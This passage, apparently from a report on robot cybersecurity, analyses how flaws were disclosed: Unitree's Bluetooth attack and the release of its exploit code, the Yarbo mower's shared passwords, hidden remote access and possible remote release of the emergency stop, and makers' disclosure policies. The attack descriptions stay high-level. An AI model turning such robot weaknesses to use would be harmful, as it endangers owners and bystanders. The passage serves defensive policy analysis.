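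Two other problems make firmware updates a less dependable remedy. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that malicious software already on a robot could stop it from installing new firmware without the owner knowing. The updates were also weakly protected across Unitree's current products in February 2026, a flaw catalogued in NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*. This weakness makes it harder for an owner to be sure that an update is genuine.

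New flaws have continued to appear. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a critical flaw, published on 24 October, in Go2 firmware 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 and reports no known exploitation. Unitree isn't necessarily worse than its competitors, because researchers concentrate on it mainly for the availability and affordability of its robots, Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics told IEEE Spectrum.

Slow repairs are common elsewhere too. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of published flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the group found confirmed evidence that 127 of 255 robot flaws (49.8%) had been fixed, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Some manufacturers may have fixed flaws without telling anyone, as Unitree did with the Go1, so the true share of robot flaws fixed could be higher.

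### Publishing working code before a fix

Along with a description of the attack, Makris and Finisterre released a program to carry it out, an Android app and several ready-made commands, so a person with little technical skill could try it on any affected robot nearby. They had shared the app privately with testers two weeks earlier.

Working code proves that a flaw is real, which mattered because Unitree had let its conversation with the researchers lapse. The company announced its fixes within nine days of publication. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) points out that going public at least warns owners and directs them to workarounds. Code also lets outsiders check a manufacturer's claims. After an update, a laboratory can run the attack on its own robot to see whether it still works, without waiting for the company to name the repaired version.

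Unitree's customers also benefited in a more unusual way, because one of the ready-made commands opened administrator access to the robot, which an owner could use to make fixes that Unitree had not provided. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". Few police officers or shop managers would attempt this, but a university robotics group might.

The argument against releasing the code is that most owners didn't need it to protect themselves. Mayoral-Vilches advised them to switch off Bluetooth and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network, and a warning could have included that advice without supplying an attack. Because the attack could spread between robots, one careless experiment near a group of them might have affected people who had never heard of the flaw. The release also put pressure on a company that could not repair the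 robots immediately, and it increased the risk to owners and anyone standing nearby.

The invented rates from the earlier model of publication help compare these arguments. Suppose Unitree had needed two years to repair the flaw. At 0.5 exploitations a month, secrecy would have led to 12. If publishing working code raised the rate to 10 a month and half the owners protected their robots, there would have been 12 exploitations in about ten weeks. Publishing the code would therefore have done less harm than secrecy only if it brought owners a fix in less than about ten weeks. A warning without code again looks much better, since it could do no more harm than secrecy if about half the owners responded.

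The real rates are unknown, and the finders could fairly reply that Unitree might have ignored a warning without code, as it had ignored the keys that Makris posted in July. But keys mean little to customers or journalists. A filmed demonstration on the finders' own robot, with advice to switch off Bluetooth, would also have attracted attention. The finders could have held back the code for another month or two and released it if Unitree still did nothing. They were justified in publishing after 129 days, but releasing the attack program on the same day was much harder to justify, because Unitree had never had to answer a public warning about this flaw.

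Laflamme's detailed write-up of both routes also gave attackers a good deal of help, but he waited to publish it until Unitree's server no longer supported the Bluetooth attack he had demonstrated. Publishing the chatbot route was harder to justify, since an attacker on the robot's network could still use it. If he had withheld that part for five more days, owners would at least have had new firmware to install.

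Makris and Finisterre announced in 2025 that they would publish any further Unitree flaws without telling the company first. Their decision was understandable after their experience, but Laflamme's experience shows why such a rule needs revisiting. Without notice, Unitree could not have added the ownership check before the details of the Bluetooth attack became public, and any G1 EDU within range of an attacker would have been vulnerable.

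## Yarbo's robot mower: publication after 25 days, 2026

Andreas Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April 2026 and published his findings about its robot mower 25 days later, on 7 May, when owners had no fix. He had waited 129 days before he and Finisterre published his previous robot disclosure, the Unitree Bluetooth attack. By 8 May, Yarbo had admitted that his main findings were right and said it had switched off the remote access he had uncovered.

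Yarbo's product is a tracked robot that weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms), costs about $5,000 and pushes or pulls attachments, including a mower, a snow blower and a leaf blower. The mower has two cutting discs with five blades each. The company gives New York as its headquarters but is another name for Hanyang Tech of Shenzhen, according to *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, an article on the technology site The Verge (Hollister, 2026).

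### How access to one robot became access to all

Makris studied Yarbo's phone app in March and the robot's files in April. He found that every robot had the same administrator password. An owner could change it, but the next firmware update restored the old one.

The robots also ran a hidden remote-access service that let anyone with the password log in over the internet and take complete control of the robot's computer. AHA! reported that owners couldn't switch the service off in the settings and that it survived a factory reset. An intruder could also install software that would survive later updates, so changing the password alone might not remove someone who already had access.

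The third weakness was in the channel that carries commands and status reports. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7415* (2026) explains that the robot's firmware allowed anonymous connections to this channel. Anyone connected could pick out a particular robot. TechSpot reported that Makris needed only a serial number to steer one and watch its camera feeds. He could also see owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations.

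Yarbo did not dispute that outsiders could gain access, but it disputed some of the details. It said that the mechanism for restoring deleted files was meant to keep the robot reliable, and that some findings concerned old servers, test settings or versions customized for dealers.

### The emergency stop

Makris told Hollister that if someone pressed the mower's red emergency stop button, an attacker could send another command to release it. This is the most alarming of his findings and the one with the least published evidence. Hollister doesn't describe a test of the button, and Yarbo called the "core technical findings" accurate without mentioning the stop button.

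It is also unclear how much access an attacker needed. Hollister writes that the robot's built-in commands could override its safety features, which suggests the open command channel was enough. Kaspersky's *Yarbo’s robot mower* (2026) describes an attacker with administrator access restarting the machine. The difference matters because Yarbo secured the administrator accounts before it finished securing the command channel.

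If Makris is right, the button worked at least partly through software. Under ISO 13850, the general machinery standard for emergency stops, a reset should require a deliberate action by a person at the button. This is because people press the stop so that they can approach the machine, perhaps to pull a branch out of the blades, and they assume that it will stay still until they release the button. An attacker watching through the cameras could restart the mower while they are close to it.

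Yarbo's later updates limit who can send commands, but the company doesn't say in its announcements whether a remote command can still release the stop. If it can, someone who stole an owner's account might be able to release it. Separating the stop button from the network would remove that risk, though it could require new hardware.

### How many robots were exposed

The published figures differ partly because they count different things.

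| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hollister | About 5,400 | Robots on Makris's map of the United States and Europe |
| Hollister | Over 11,000 | Robots Makris was tracking worldwide |
| TechSpot | About 11,000, of which roughly 5,000 in the US | Robots whose data Makris could view |
| Kaspersky | About 6,000 | Mowers Makris was tracking when he published |

Hollister's figures are probably the most reliable, because he saw the map and spoke to Makris. TechSpot may have mistaken the combined US and European total for a US figure. Kaspersky doesn't explain its lower number.

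Fewer than 11,000 robots could have cut someone in May, but none of the sources gives the number that had a mower attached. A robot this heavy can injure someone even when it is fitted with a leaf blower instead. Some of the robots were at businesses, university campuses and government buildings, according to TechSpot, so passers-by were also at risk.

### The first reply and the decision to publish

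Makris could not find a security contact or a bug bounty programme, so he wrote to customer support. The staff told him that remote access was a safe feature that engineers used only to diagnose customers' problems, and that his robot remained "completely secure and under your exclusive control". Yarbo at first gave The Verge a similar answer, saying that outsiders could not reach its diagnostic system.

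Hollister writes that Makris published without giving Yarbo time to fix the problem. The two sides had not agreed on the 25 days, which were the time from first contact to publication. The problem was also no longer fully secret by 30 April, when Makris demonstrated the remote access at an AHA! meeting. Under CERT/CC's 45-day rule, publication would have come on 27 May. A 90-day period would have lasted until 11 July, well into the mowing season.

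Makris gave two main reasons for not waiting. The first was that Yarbo had built the remote access on purpose, so he did not consider it an accidental flaw. This is a weak reason for a short embargo, since a deliberate feature takes just as long to remove and owners are no safer in the meantime. The second was that Yarbo had denied there was a problem, and he doubted it would act without public embarrassment. This reason is stronger, because waiting helps owners only if someone is using the time to prepare a fix.

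He might still have asked CISA to pressure the company. CISA probably already had a report about the same robots.

### Demonstrations on a stranger's robot and on a journalist

While Hollister watched on a video call, Makris interrupted a robot that was mowing a field near a house in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick. Hollister doesn't say that the owner had agreed, or whether the blades were still turning. Makris could see the surroundings only through the robot's cameras.

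This first demonstration deserves more criticism than the famous one that followed. Anyone in that field would have been unaware that a stranger was driving the machine. Cynerio had avoided most dangerous actions when it took control of hospital robots, and Makris could have made the same point on a robot whose owner had given permission.

He had permission for the second. Hollister visited two owners in California, who confirmed that the Wi-Fi passwords Makris had found were theirs. One owner, the retired network architect Matt Petach, let the two men use his mower and compared poor security to a chainsaw without a handguard or a brake. Hollister then lay down in the mower's path while Makris drove it from Germany, nearly 6,000 miles (about 9,700 kilometres) away.

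As precautions, they kept the blades from spinning and drove the robot in reverse so that its tracks would reach Hollister before its blades. The robot climbed onto his chest and pinned him to the ground before Makris moved it off him. Hollister admitted that the experiment had been less safe than he expected.

The obvious missing precaution was a second person in the garden. Petach was watching by video, and Hollister was alone at the house. If the connection had failed while the robot was on top of him, it might have stayed there with nobody to help. Someone standing beside it could have pressed the emergency stop. That would have been useful despite Makris's finding, since Makris had no wish to release the stop.

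Hollister wanted to know whether the mower would detect an obstacle and stop. A weighted dummy would have tested that almost as well. Kaspersky concluded from the result that the robot has no hardwired protection against obstacles, but a single run in reverse under remote control can't establish that or show how the robot behaves when it mows forwards by itself.

Hollister was an adult who understood the attack and agreed to take part, and the machine's owner agreed too, but their consent doesn't make up for a missing safety measure, particularly one as simple as asking a colleague to stand nearby. The demonstration did make the danger clear to people who would never read a security advisory. Quieter demonstrations on Universal Robots' arms had done little to get that company to act, so it is understandable that a journalist would try something more dramatic. Putting a person under the machine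 made the article more striking but added little to the technical evidence.

The story also became less accurate as others repeated it. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) wrongly says Makris himself was under the mower. The OECD's AI incident monitor classifies the event as an incident that caused harm rather than a hazard. Its machine-generated explanation, in *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers*, counts the physical danger to the person in the mower's path as one of the harms. Anyone using such databases to count robot injuries would need to separate staged tests from accidents.

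### Yarbo's response

In a statement on 8 May, Yarbo (2026) thanked Makris and accepted that its first reply had not reflected the seriousness of the problem. Kenneth Kohlmann, the co-founder who signed it, took personal responsibility. The company's actions over the following weeks fell into several stages:

| Date in 2026 | Yarbo's action |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Says it has developed a fix for one problem with permissions |
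| 8 May | Says it has disabled the remote-access tunnels and reset the administrator passwords |
| 9 May | Date of its new disclosure policy |
| 11 May | Promises to make remote access optional; the first 1,000 robots have new firmware |
| Undated, after 8 May | Reports that it has withdrawn the old shared passwords |
| Undated, second phase | Releases firmware 3.13.11 and app 3.18.6 |

Yarbo made the quickest changes on its own servers, as Unitree had done. Makris had not yet been able to check the changes when he spoke to The Verge (Hollister, 2026, *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*), but he said the company was now talking to him directly and treating the repairs as its highest priority.

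Yarbo took longer to decide what to do about remote access. On 8 May, it planned to keep remote access for authorized staff, with the user's permission and a record of each session. Its spokespeople argued the next day that removing it completely would make it harder to solve customers' problems, including safety problems. By 11 May the company had changed its mind. In *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (Hollister, 2026), Kohlmann promised that there would be no remote access unless an owner chose to install it, and said that Makris might be able to check the result. An outside check would be valuable because Yarbo was also locking owners out of the administrator account, which makes it harder for them to see what is running on their robots.

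The new firmware reached owners in waves, starting with 1,000 robots, about 9% of the 11,000 that Makris had tracked. In its first progress report, Yarbo (2026) wrote that the old passwords no longer worked and that it had disabled the server connections used for remote access. The report didn't give a firmware version number, so owners couldn't use one to check whether their robots had these changes.

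The second phase dealt with the command channel. According to Yarbo, each robot now uses its own certificate to obtain temporary login details, and users can send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use. This should prevent someone who compromises one robot from controlling the rest. On 2 July, Kaspersky still thought it was unclear whether Yarbo had fixed every flaw.

Malwarebytes praised Yarbo for crediting the researcher and explaining its plans plainly, which seems fair for the days after 7 May. Owners on Yarbo's forum were mostly grateful, but one who looked after a robot at a college complained about a network fault that support had promised to fix a year earlier.

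### The separate report to CISA

Markus Lassfolk of the Swedish security company Truesec reported two flaws to CISA, the shared login details in Yarbo's app and the missing access checks on its servers. CISA published them on 11 June. Both flaws overlap with the open command channel that Makris described.

CISA doesn't state when Lassfolk made his report, but it probably had the report by 28 April, nine days before Makris published. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure Missing Authorization* (2026) shows that the agency reserved a CVE number for the permissions flaw on that date. This isn't certain evidence, because an organization can reserve numbers before it knows how it will use them. But CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure Use of Hard-coded Credentials* (2026) shows that it reserved the number for the shared login details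 separately, on 1 June, which suggests that it takes numbers as it needs them.

CISA and AHA! seem to have been preparing notices about the same robots in the same week without working together. CISA credits only Lassfolk, and the links in its CVE records lead only to its own pages. AHA! issued separate CVE numbers for Makris's findings. It had reserved them on 29 April, less than 17 hours after CISA reserved its first.

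If CISA received the report on 28 April, it published its advisory 44 days later. By then Makris's findings had been public for 35 days. CISA may have been waiting for Yarbo to finish its repairs, since it told owners to install app version 3.17.4 and said a server update from May would fix the rest. But once the story was in the news, keeping quiet about the danger no longer protected anyone. A short notice on 8 May telling owners to disconnect their robots would have been more useful than a full advisory in June.

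CISA's general advice was also better suited to factories than to gardens. CISA recommended isolating control systems from business networks and avoiding email scams, but did not advise owners to keep people away from the robot or detach the mower. An owner who installed only the app version CISA named would have missed Yarbo's second phase.

### What early publication achieved and what it risked

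Yarbo had responded to private contact with little more than reassurance. Within a day of publication, the company apologized and ended open remote access, and within four days it promised to make the feature optional. Publication therefore seems to have sped up the fix.

Yarbo faced other pressure besides Makris's write-up. The Verge had been asking questions before the article appeared. The fix Yarbo mentioned on 7 May concerned permissions between its app and its servers, a problem closely resembling the one Lassfolk reported to CISA. Yarbo may therefore have started that repair because of CISA, although it attributed the work to an internal review. Its sudden change of tone is easier to credit to Makris and Hollister.

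Lassfolk's report supports Makris's decision in another way. Two researchers found similar weaknesses in one spring, so an attacker might well have found them too.

The main risk was that somebody would use the findings before Yarbo could respond. Attackers had roughly a day before the company said it had closed the tunnels, but the command channel remained a concern for longer. Yarbo's first progress report doesn't list access controls for it among the completed repairs. As of 11 June, CISA knew of no public exploitation. That is mildly reassuring, but attacks could have gone unnoticed, because an owner whose mower wandered off would probably blame a software fault, and Yarbo was only beginning to keep proper records of remote access.

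Owners who had disconnected their robots had to reconnect them to get the new firmware. Yarbo's instructions on 8 May were confusing. The company told owners to connect their robots to receive the update, then said it would notify them when the update was ready. The first wave was expected within a week, so anyone who reconnected immediately could have left a vulnerable robot online for days. Yarbo promised that staying offline would not affect the warranty.

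Waiting for the notification was safer. Yarbo later estimated that the update took about 30 minutes. Owners could have removed the mower attachment first, kept children and pets out of the garden and used a guest Wi-Fi network. Yarbo's statement suggested none of these precautions, though they would have fit in a few lines.

As with the Unitree attack, Makris could have held back the technical details for a while after the first publicity. Hollister had already confirmed the central claims with two owners and their machines, and Yarbo stopped denying the problem on 8 May. Makris later reported further flaws to Yarbo, this time through coordinated disclosure.

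## What robot makers' disclosure policies promise

Yarbo dated its vulnerability disclosure policy 9 May 2026, two days after Makris published his findings. Several other robot makers issued or revised theirs that August and September, probably in part because of European law on connected products. These policies set out where finders should send a report and what response they can expect. Most also include safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the company's rules.

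The rules cover how finders may test a robot and when they may publish. A finder who breaks them can still publish, but has no assurance that the company won't take legal action. A researcher working alone may be less willing than a large security firm to accept that risk, so the wording of the rules can affect whether a dangerous flaw becomes public.

### The policies compared

Universal Robots' current policy took effect on 26 August 2026, and AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) followed on 4 September. AgiBot, based in Shanghai, and UBTECH, based in Shenzhen, both make humanoids and other robots. Two Swiss companies also have policies. ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, and KEMARO, which makes industrial cleaning robots, has a *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. ECOVACS, a Chinese maker of household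 robots, combines its rules with a scale for rating flaws (ECOVACS, 2024).

Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers the common packages of ROS 2. LAB R7, part of VicOne, a security company rather than a robot maker, assigns CVE numbers for vulnerabilities in robots and other AI-controlled machines.

| Policy | First reply | Target for a fix | When the finder may publish | Rules on physical danger |
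|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots | Automatic receipt at once | None | When both sides agree | Highest priority for safety functions; no testing of them |
| AgiBot | 5 business days | Fix or mitigation update in 90 days, where feasible | By agreement, after a reasonable period | None |
| UBTECH | 5 working days | 90 days from confirmation | After the advisory, or with written consent | General ban on harming users |
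| Yarbo | "Timely" | None | After a patch, or with written approval | Testers must not impair public safety |
| ANYbotics | 3 business days | Date based on severity | After a reasonable time | No safe harbour for tests that risk physical harm |
| KEMARO | 3 business days | 90 days from a validated report | After a reasonable opportunity to fix | No safe harbour for tests that risk physical harm |
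| ECOVACS | No set time | Depends on severity and complexity | Only with explicit authorization | None |
| Open Robotics (ROS 2) | Normally 2 business days | Estimate after assessment | After a fix or 90 days | No tests on working robots without the owner's consent |
| VicOne (LAB R7) | No set time | None | After a coordinated timeline | Covers flaws with physical effects; no faster handling |

AgiBot and UBTECH might meet their 90-day targets without fixing a flaw within 90 days of receiving a report. AgiBot's target is a "remediation or mitigation update", which might only be advice to switch something off. UBTECH allows itself five working days to acknowledge a report and another 30 days to accept it. If the 90 days start on acceptance, UBTECH could take until 6 July, 127 days, to meet its target for a report received on 1 March. It may also ask for more time if a change to low-level firmware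 needs complex validation, as a fix to a robot's safety functions probably would.

Open Robotics lets finders publish after 90 days even if there is no fix, so a flaw reported on 1 March could become public on 30 May. August Robotics asks for at least 120 days, which would move that date to 29 June at the earliest. Universal Robots, Yarbo and ECOVACS give no date after which a finder may publish an unfixed flaw without permission.

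Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, has a stricter policy still. Its *Vulnerability Reporting* page tells finders not to give details to any third party until the company can confirm that the flaw is completely fixed. Read literally, this would bar a finder from asking CISA for help even if the company never replied. KUKA, a German maker of industrial arms, asks finders to keep a discovery "absolutely confidential" and not to make it public before it is fixed.

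ABB's *Report Security Vulnerabilities* requires finders to get written consent before disclosing any flaw, even a resolved one. This rule shouldn't count as ABB's policy on robots, because the programme it belongs to covers the company's websites and sends product flaws to a separate channel.

KEMARO is the only manufacturer in the table that mentions a much shorter timetable for certain cases. It applies when a flaw is being actively exploited, which is also when CERT/CC and Anthropic shorten theirs. No company in the table shortens the embargo because a flaw could injure someone.

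### High priority without a deadline

Universal Robots treats physical danger separately. If finders believe they can affect a safety function, the company tells them to stop immediately, leave the robot powered down and report at once. It gives these reports its highest priority. On its reporting form, it also asks finders to state explicitly any effect on the robot's motion or safety functions, so the security team doesn't have to infer the danger from a technical description.

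Universal Robots belongs to the US group Teradyne, whose security team also handles reports for a sister company, Mobile Industrial Robots, which makes mobile robots for factories and hospitals. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Product Security* extends the same stop-and-report rule to unauthorized movement and to attacks that change what a robot perceives. This is sensible, since a mobile robot can run someone over while all its safety functions still work. Teradyne's staff immediately escalate anything involving a safety function or unauthorized motion in these robots. They probably do the same for Universal Robots, which uses the same process.

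Both companies use "escalation" to mean escalation within the business. Mobile Industrial Robots will also notify a regulator or national response team where the law requires it, but doesn't promise to do so just because someone could get hurt.

OMRON Robotics' *Product Security Incident Response* describes a more systematic way to set priorities. OMRON calculates a CVSS 3.1 score, then rates the flaw critical, high, medium or low after considering safety impact, how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw in a factory, and how many robots are in use. Critical flaws get immediate attention and faster development. Considering safety impact could raise the priority of a flaw like Unitree's Bluetooth one, whose score of 7.3 didn't reflect the danger to bystanders. OMRON doesn't explain how much weight safety carries, so outsiders can't predict a flaw's rating.

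ECOVACS's severity scale is a poor fit for machines that move because it doesn't include injury. Its critical device flaws include ones that could cost users a lot of money, permanently disable a device, or allow remote control and theft of private information. A dangerous flaw may still rank high because it gives an attacker control, but a flaw that only stops a robot from detecting a child would be hard to rank.

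AgiBot's disclosure policy explicitly covers safety control modules, but the company asks finders to describe impact in terms of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Finders can add physical dangers, such as the robot falling on someone.

A finder cannot tell whether Universal Robots has kept its promise of "highest priority", because the company gives no figure for how quickly it handles critical reports. *Coordinated Disclosure*, a companion page last modified on 31 August 2026, says the company typically processes non-critical reports within five business days, which suggests that it handles critical ones faster.

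A fixed repair deadline may be unrealistic. Mobile Industrial Robots says its timetable depends partly on validating and qualifying each fix before release. A deadline for telling owners how to protect themselves would be much easier to meet. Universal Robots could promise a warning and interim advice within 30 days for any flaw that affects a safety function, as the FDA expects for medical devices with uncontrolled risk. OMRON already offers workarounds and network controls when a permanent fix needs more time, but it sets no deadline for them either.

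In 2022, the *Responsible Disclosure* policy of Cobalt Robotics, a maker of security-guard robots, set a target of only ten business days for critical issues. The policy didn't define "critical", and much of it concerned web domains and data, where problems are generally quicker to fix than in a robot's firmware.

### The right to withhold disclosure

On the companion page, Universal Robots reserves the right to withhold disclosure of a flaw if it believes publishing it would expose users to "excessive risk". It would then work with the finder on a timeline that benefits customers and the public.

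There is a good case for withholding some information. Suppose only new hardware can repair a safety controller, and the robots can't work without their network connection. If 10% of owners protect themselves, the earlier model gives nine exploitations a month after full publication, compared with 0.5 while the flaw stays secret. Even a warning without details would do some harm if it raised the rate among unprotected robots to one a month, because the expected total would be 0.9, up from 0.5.

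This result holds only if owners can do almost nothing useful about the danger. But most factories can keep people out of a robot arm's reach, even if they have to slow production or put up a temporary fence. An attacker might still damage the robot, but would be much less likely to injure anyone. Owners can take this precaution only if someone tells them about the danger.

The right to withhold is also very broad. Universal Robots doesn't define excessive risk and decides for itself what qualifies, even though bad publicity could cost it sales. It doesn't distinguish between a flaw's technical details and its existence, so it could withhold both. Publication is easier to call too risky when the possible injury is more severe, which is also when an owner would more want to know about the flaw.

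Universal Robots was slow to respond to IOActive, and later to Alias Robotics' 90-day deadline. It handled the 2026 Dashboard Server flaw much better, but a policy also has to work when cooperation breaks down. The companion page describes no procedure for a disagreement about the timeline. Under the main policy, finders are to keep quiet until both sides agree to publish, so a disagreement would prolong the secrecy.

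Mayoral-Vilches argues in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) that deadlines are ethically necessary because slow repairs give attackers time to find a flaw. He also wants technical details published after a repair so that other researchers can learn from them. He helped shape Alias's disclosure policy, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives. He criticizes the ROS 2 policy for lacking a deadline, but its current text gives 90 days. His general argument applies well to Universal Robots, whose policy sets no end date for secrecy.

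A narrower right would be easier to defend. The company could withhold technical details for a fixed period, such as 60 days, while warning owners about the danger. If it wanted longer, it could ask CISA or CERT/CC to review its reasons. The coordinator might well agree that a hardware replacement needs more time, and the finder would have less reason to suspect the company of delaying to protect its reputation.

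Makers of industrial robots can also warn known customers privately. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial arms, says it may tell customers about vulnerabilities individually. This might protect a few dozen factories without alerting every attacker, but it could miss owners who bought a robot second-hand.

Other companies restrict disclosure more broadly. Makris published after 25 days and would have lost safe harbour under the policy Yarbo adopted two days later. ECOVACS bars finders from discussing vulnerability details publicly without its explicit authorization and reserves the right to take legal action. It makes no exception for flaws it has already repaired. Such a rule can't stop criminals from finding the same flaws independently.

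### Bans on testing safety functions

Universal Robots requires finders to test in a secured, unoccupied cell, isolate the network and remove any payload that could cause harm. Even then, they may not try to "influence, bypass, disable or measure the response" of the safety system, including emergency stops, protective stops, safety limits and safety settings.

The precautions make sense because the robot can fracture a skull. Someone also has to enter the cell after a test, and the robot could later return to work with altered safety settings. IOActive's attack showed that a routine check may not reveal the change. Leaving the robot powered down protects anyone who might otherwise switch it on and assume its safety limits still apply.

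The complete ban is harder to justify when nobody is in the robot's cell. Integrators measure how robots stop as part of validation, so such testing isn't unusual for trained people with suitable equipment. Attackers will ignore the ban, and it would now prohibit experiments that produced some of the most useful evidence about robot safety, including IOActive's attack and Maggi and Pogliani's motion server tests. Without such tests, owners would know less about how robots fail and which protections work.

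The rule also makes reports weaker, because a finder has to stop as soon as a safety function seems vulnerable, even though Universal Robots asks for numbered steps that reproduce the flaw. The company's engineers can finish the test, and they are probably better equipped to do it safely, but owners then depend on the company to publish what they find. In May 2026, neither Universal Robots nor CISA told owners whether the Dashboard Server flaw could affect the arm's safety limits.

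The policy accepts the company's simulator for reproducing flaws, so the finder may be able to demonstrate part of an attack there. A simulator can show that a setting changes, but not whether a physical circuit cuts power to the motors.

KEMARO's slightly looser rule bars finders from interfering with a robot's movement, sensors or stop buttons if doing so could endanger someone. The company warns that this includes the finder's own robot, because testing can still make it behave unpredictably. A careful test from outside a fenced area might comply, although a finder would be wise to ask first. August Robotics limits firmware tests to isolated, non-production environments, which addresses the main danger without banning a whole area of research.

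ANYbotics invites reports on its online services and on robots that it owns and operates, but it forbids testing on robots that its customers own and operate. The literal wording bars a university that buys one of its robots from testing its own machine. ANYbotics may have meant to forbid only the testing of other people's robots, but the policy should make this clear so that researchers know whether they can rely on safe harbour.

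Yarbo's disclosure policy excludes physical disassembly and hardware tampering. Its rules would rightly discourage another demonstration with a person under a mower. But a researcher might need to open the machine to learn whether its red stop button cuts power directly or only sends a message to the software. This was the main unanswered question about Makris's claim that an attacker could release the stop remotely.

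The car industry offers a possible compromise. Under Tesla's *Product Security* policy, researchers can apply for pre-approval and register a particular vehicle for research. It isn't clear whether this covers Tesla's humanoid robot, but the idea would suit robots in general. A manufacturer could approve a researcher, a robot and a fenced test area, agree on the safety tests in advance, and require an inspection before the robot goes back to work. Universities with robotics laboratories could probably qualify fairly easily, but someone testing a used robot arm in a garage might not, which seems reasonable for this kind of test.

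### How the policies compare with the July 2026 guidance

CISA and its partners published their advice on disclosure programmes on 15 July 2026, six weeks before Universal Robots' policy took effect. They wrote it for software manufacturers and online services, so it doesn't cover how to test a machine that could injure the tester. It is still a useful standard for replies, deadlines and secrecy.

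FANUC, Open Robotics, ANYbotics and KEMARO aim to reply to reports within two to three business days, the period CISA gives as an example. AgiBot and UBTECH take up to five, but the extra days would rarely matter if they read urgent reports first. Universal Robots sends an automatic receipt at once but doesn't specify when a person will respond.

CISA also recommends time frames for both repair and disclosure. These can be fixed periods, minimums or maximums, or a default from which the two sides negotiate. Universal Robots, Yarbo and Boston Dynamics don't offer even a default. KEMARO, AgiBot and UBTECH set repair targets but give no clear right to publish when the time runs out. Open Robotics sets a date for publication but gives only an estimate for the fix.

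CISA advises companies to avoid blanket disclosure restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements. ECOVACS's ban on disclosure conflicts with this advice. Yarbo's ban is narrower because it covers only unpatched flaws, but Yarbo sets no repair deadline, so the ban could last as long as the flaw does. UBTECH tells finders to report flaws only through its own process, whereas CISA encourages manufacturers to work with outside coordinators.

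CISA wants companies to allow the widest possible scope for testing, because arbitrary boundaries don't constrain attackers. Universal Robots does this well for most of its technology, welcoming reports about its firmware, network services, update system and even the Dashboard Server. It normally excludes attacks that depend on a setting the operator deliberately enabled, unless the company could reasonably expect that configuration. This improves on its earlier argument that owners should keep the robots on trusted networks.

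Its ban on safety tests is partly consistent with CISA's guidance, which accepts limits on actions that could harm users and asks finders to do no more than confirm the flaw. But the ban applies even when no one is in the robot's work cell, so it is broader than preventing harm requires.

The guidance includes sample wording for a safe harbour promise, and AgiBot's promise is very similar. Boston Dynamics makes no promise about legal action and offers finders little beyond the chance that it will fix the vulnerability. It still asks them to accept a long list of duties and reserves the right to use their reports however it sees fit.

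### What a study of firmware disclosure found

In *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026) measured what router and camera manufacturers did after flaws became known. They did not study robots, but robot makers also reuse code across many models, and the person who finds a flaw often has only one or two models to test.

The team collected 54 working attacks from 2010 to 2025 and ran them against 3,569 firmware versions from 566 devices, using software that imitates the hardware. It then compared the results with the manufacturers' public notices. Its main results count each pairing of a device with an attack that works on it, so a router vulnerable to two of the attacks counts twice.

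| Result | Device–attack pairs |
|---|---|
| Attack worked on at least one firmware version | 467 |
| Manufacturer had not disclosed that the device was affected | 422 |
| Undisclosed, and the attack still worked on the latest firmware | 260 |

The 260 pairs involved 181 device models. Tay and colleagues estimated that about 1.04 million devices of these models were active and visible on the internet. These devices could remain vulnerable to a publicly documented attack even after their owners installed every available update.

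Manufacturers often failed to fix even the flaws they acknowledged. The team also compiled a larger set of 599 pairs, which included devices known only from other people's reports. Manufacturers had disclosed 107 of these and announced patches for 54 of the 107. Of the other 53, 39 involved products the manufacturer no longer supported.

Some of the 422 undisclosed results are wrong. The team checked a random sample of 60 and found 13 that didn't demonstrate the intended flaw. It reports this as 18.3%, though 13 out of 60 is 21.7%. At the higher rate, about 330 of the 422 would be correct. Nine of the 13 still exposed some other fault, so those devices weren't necessarily safe.

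The sample is also far from representative. Tay and colleagues chose newer attacks that an average programmer could recreate in less than a day, and they could run only 3,569 of the 9,156 firmware versions they collected. They also couldn't see inside the companies to learn whether a manufacturer overlooked a vulnerable model or decided not to mention it. Their figures aren't a sound basis for predicting the share of robot flaws that companies leave undisclosed.

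An advisory for one model shouldn't reassure the owner of another, because both may have the same flaw. A flaw reported in an unsupported Asus router was also present in a newer model that Asus still supported, and Unitree's Bluetooth flaw affected four models that shared the same key. CISA advises manufacturers to look for other examples of the same type of flaw. OMRON promises to identify affected products and versions, but most robot makers' policies describe only how the company will handle the reported flaw.

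There is less evidence about robots themselves. Mayoral-Vilches found that ABB had fixed some flaws within 14 days of disclosure but took more than four years on average. Several flaws in robots from Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots had gone unfixed for over a year. His figures come from the database that Alias created, and they predate both companies' current policies. A few very old flaws could also raise ABB's average a great deal.

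The policies offer the least for old robots. AgiBot, UBTECH and Yarbo exclude products they no longer support. Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots, both owned by Teradyne, do the same unless the flaw also affects a supported version. In the router and camera study, 328 of the 467 working pairs appeared after support for the device had ended. A factory may keep a robot arm much longer than a household keeps a router, and replacing the arm costs far more.

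A manufacturer can't maintain every old model forever, but it can still read vulnerability reports and warn owners. ECOVACS rates flaws in unsupported devices as informational, with a useful exception for critical ones. Robot makers could make the same exception for any flaw that might injure someone, even if they can only advise owners to disconnect the machine or keep people away from it.

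## Robot flaws found by AI, and flaws in the AI that controls the robot

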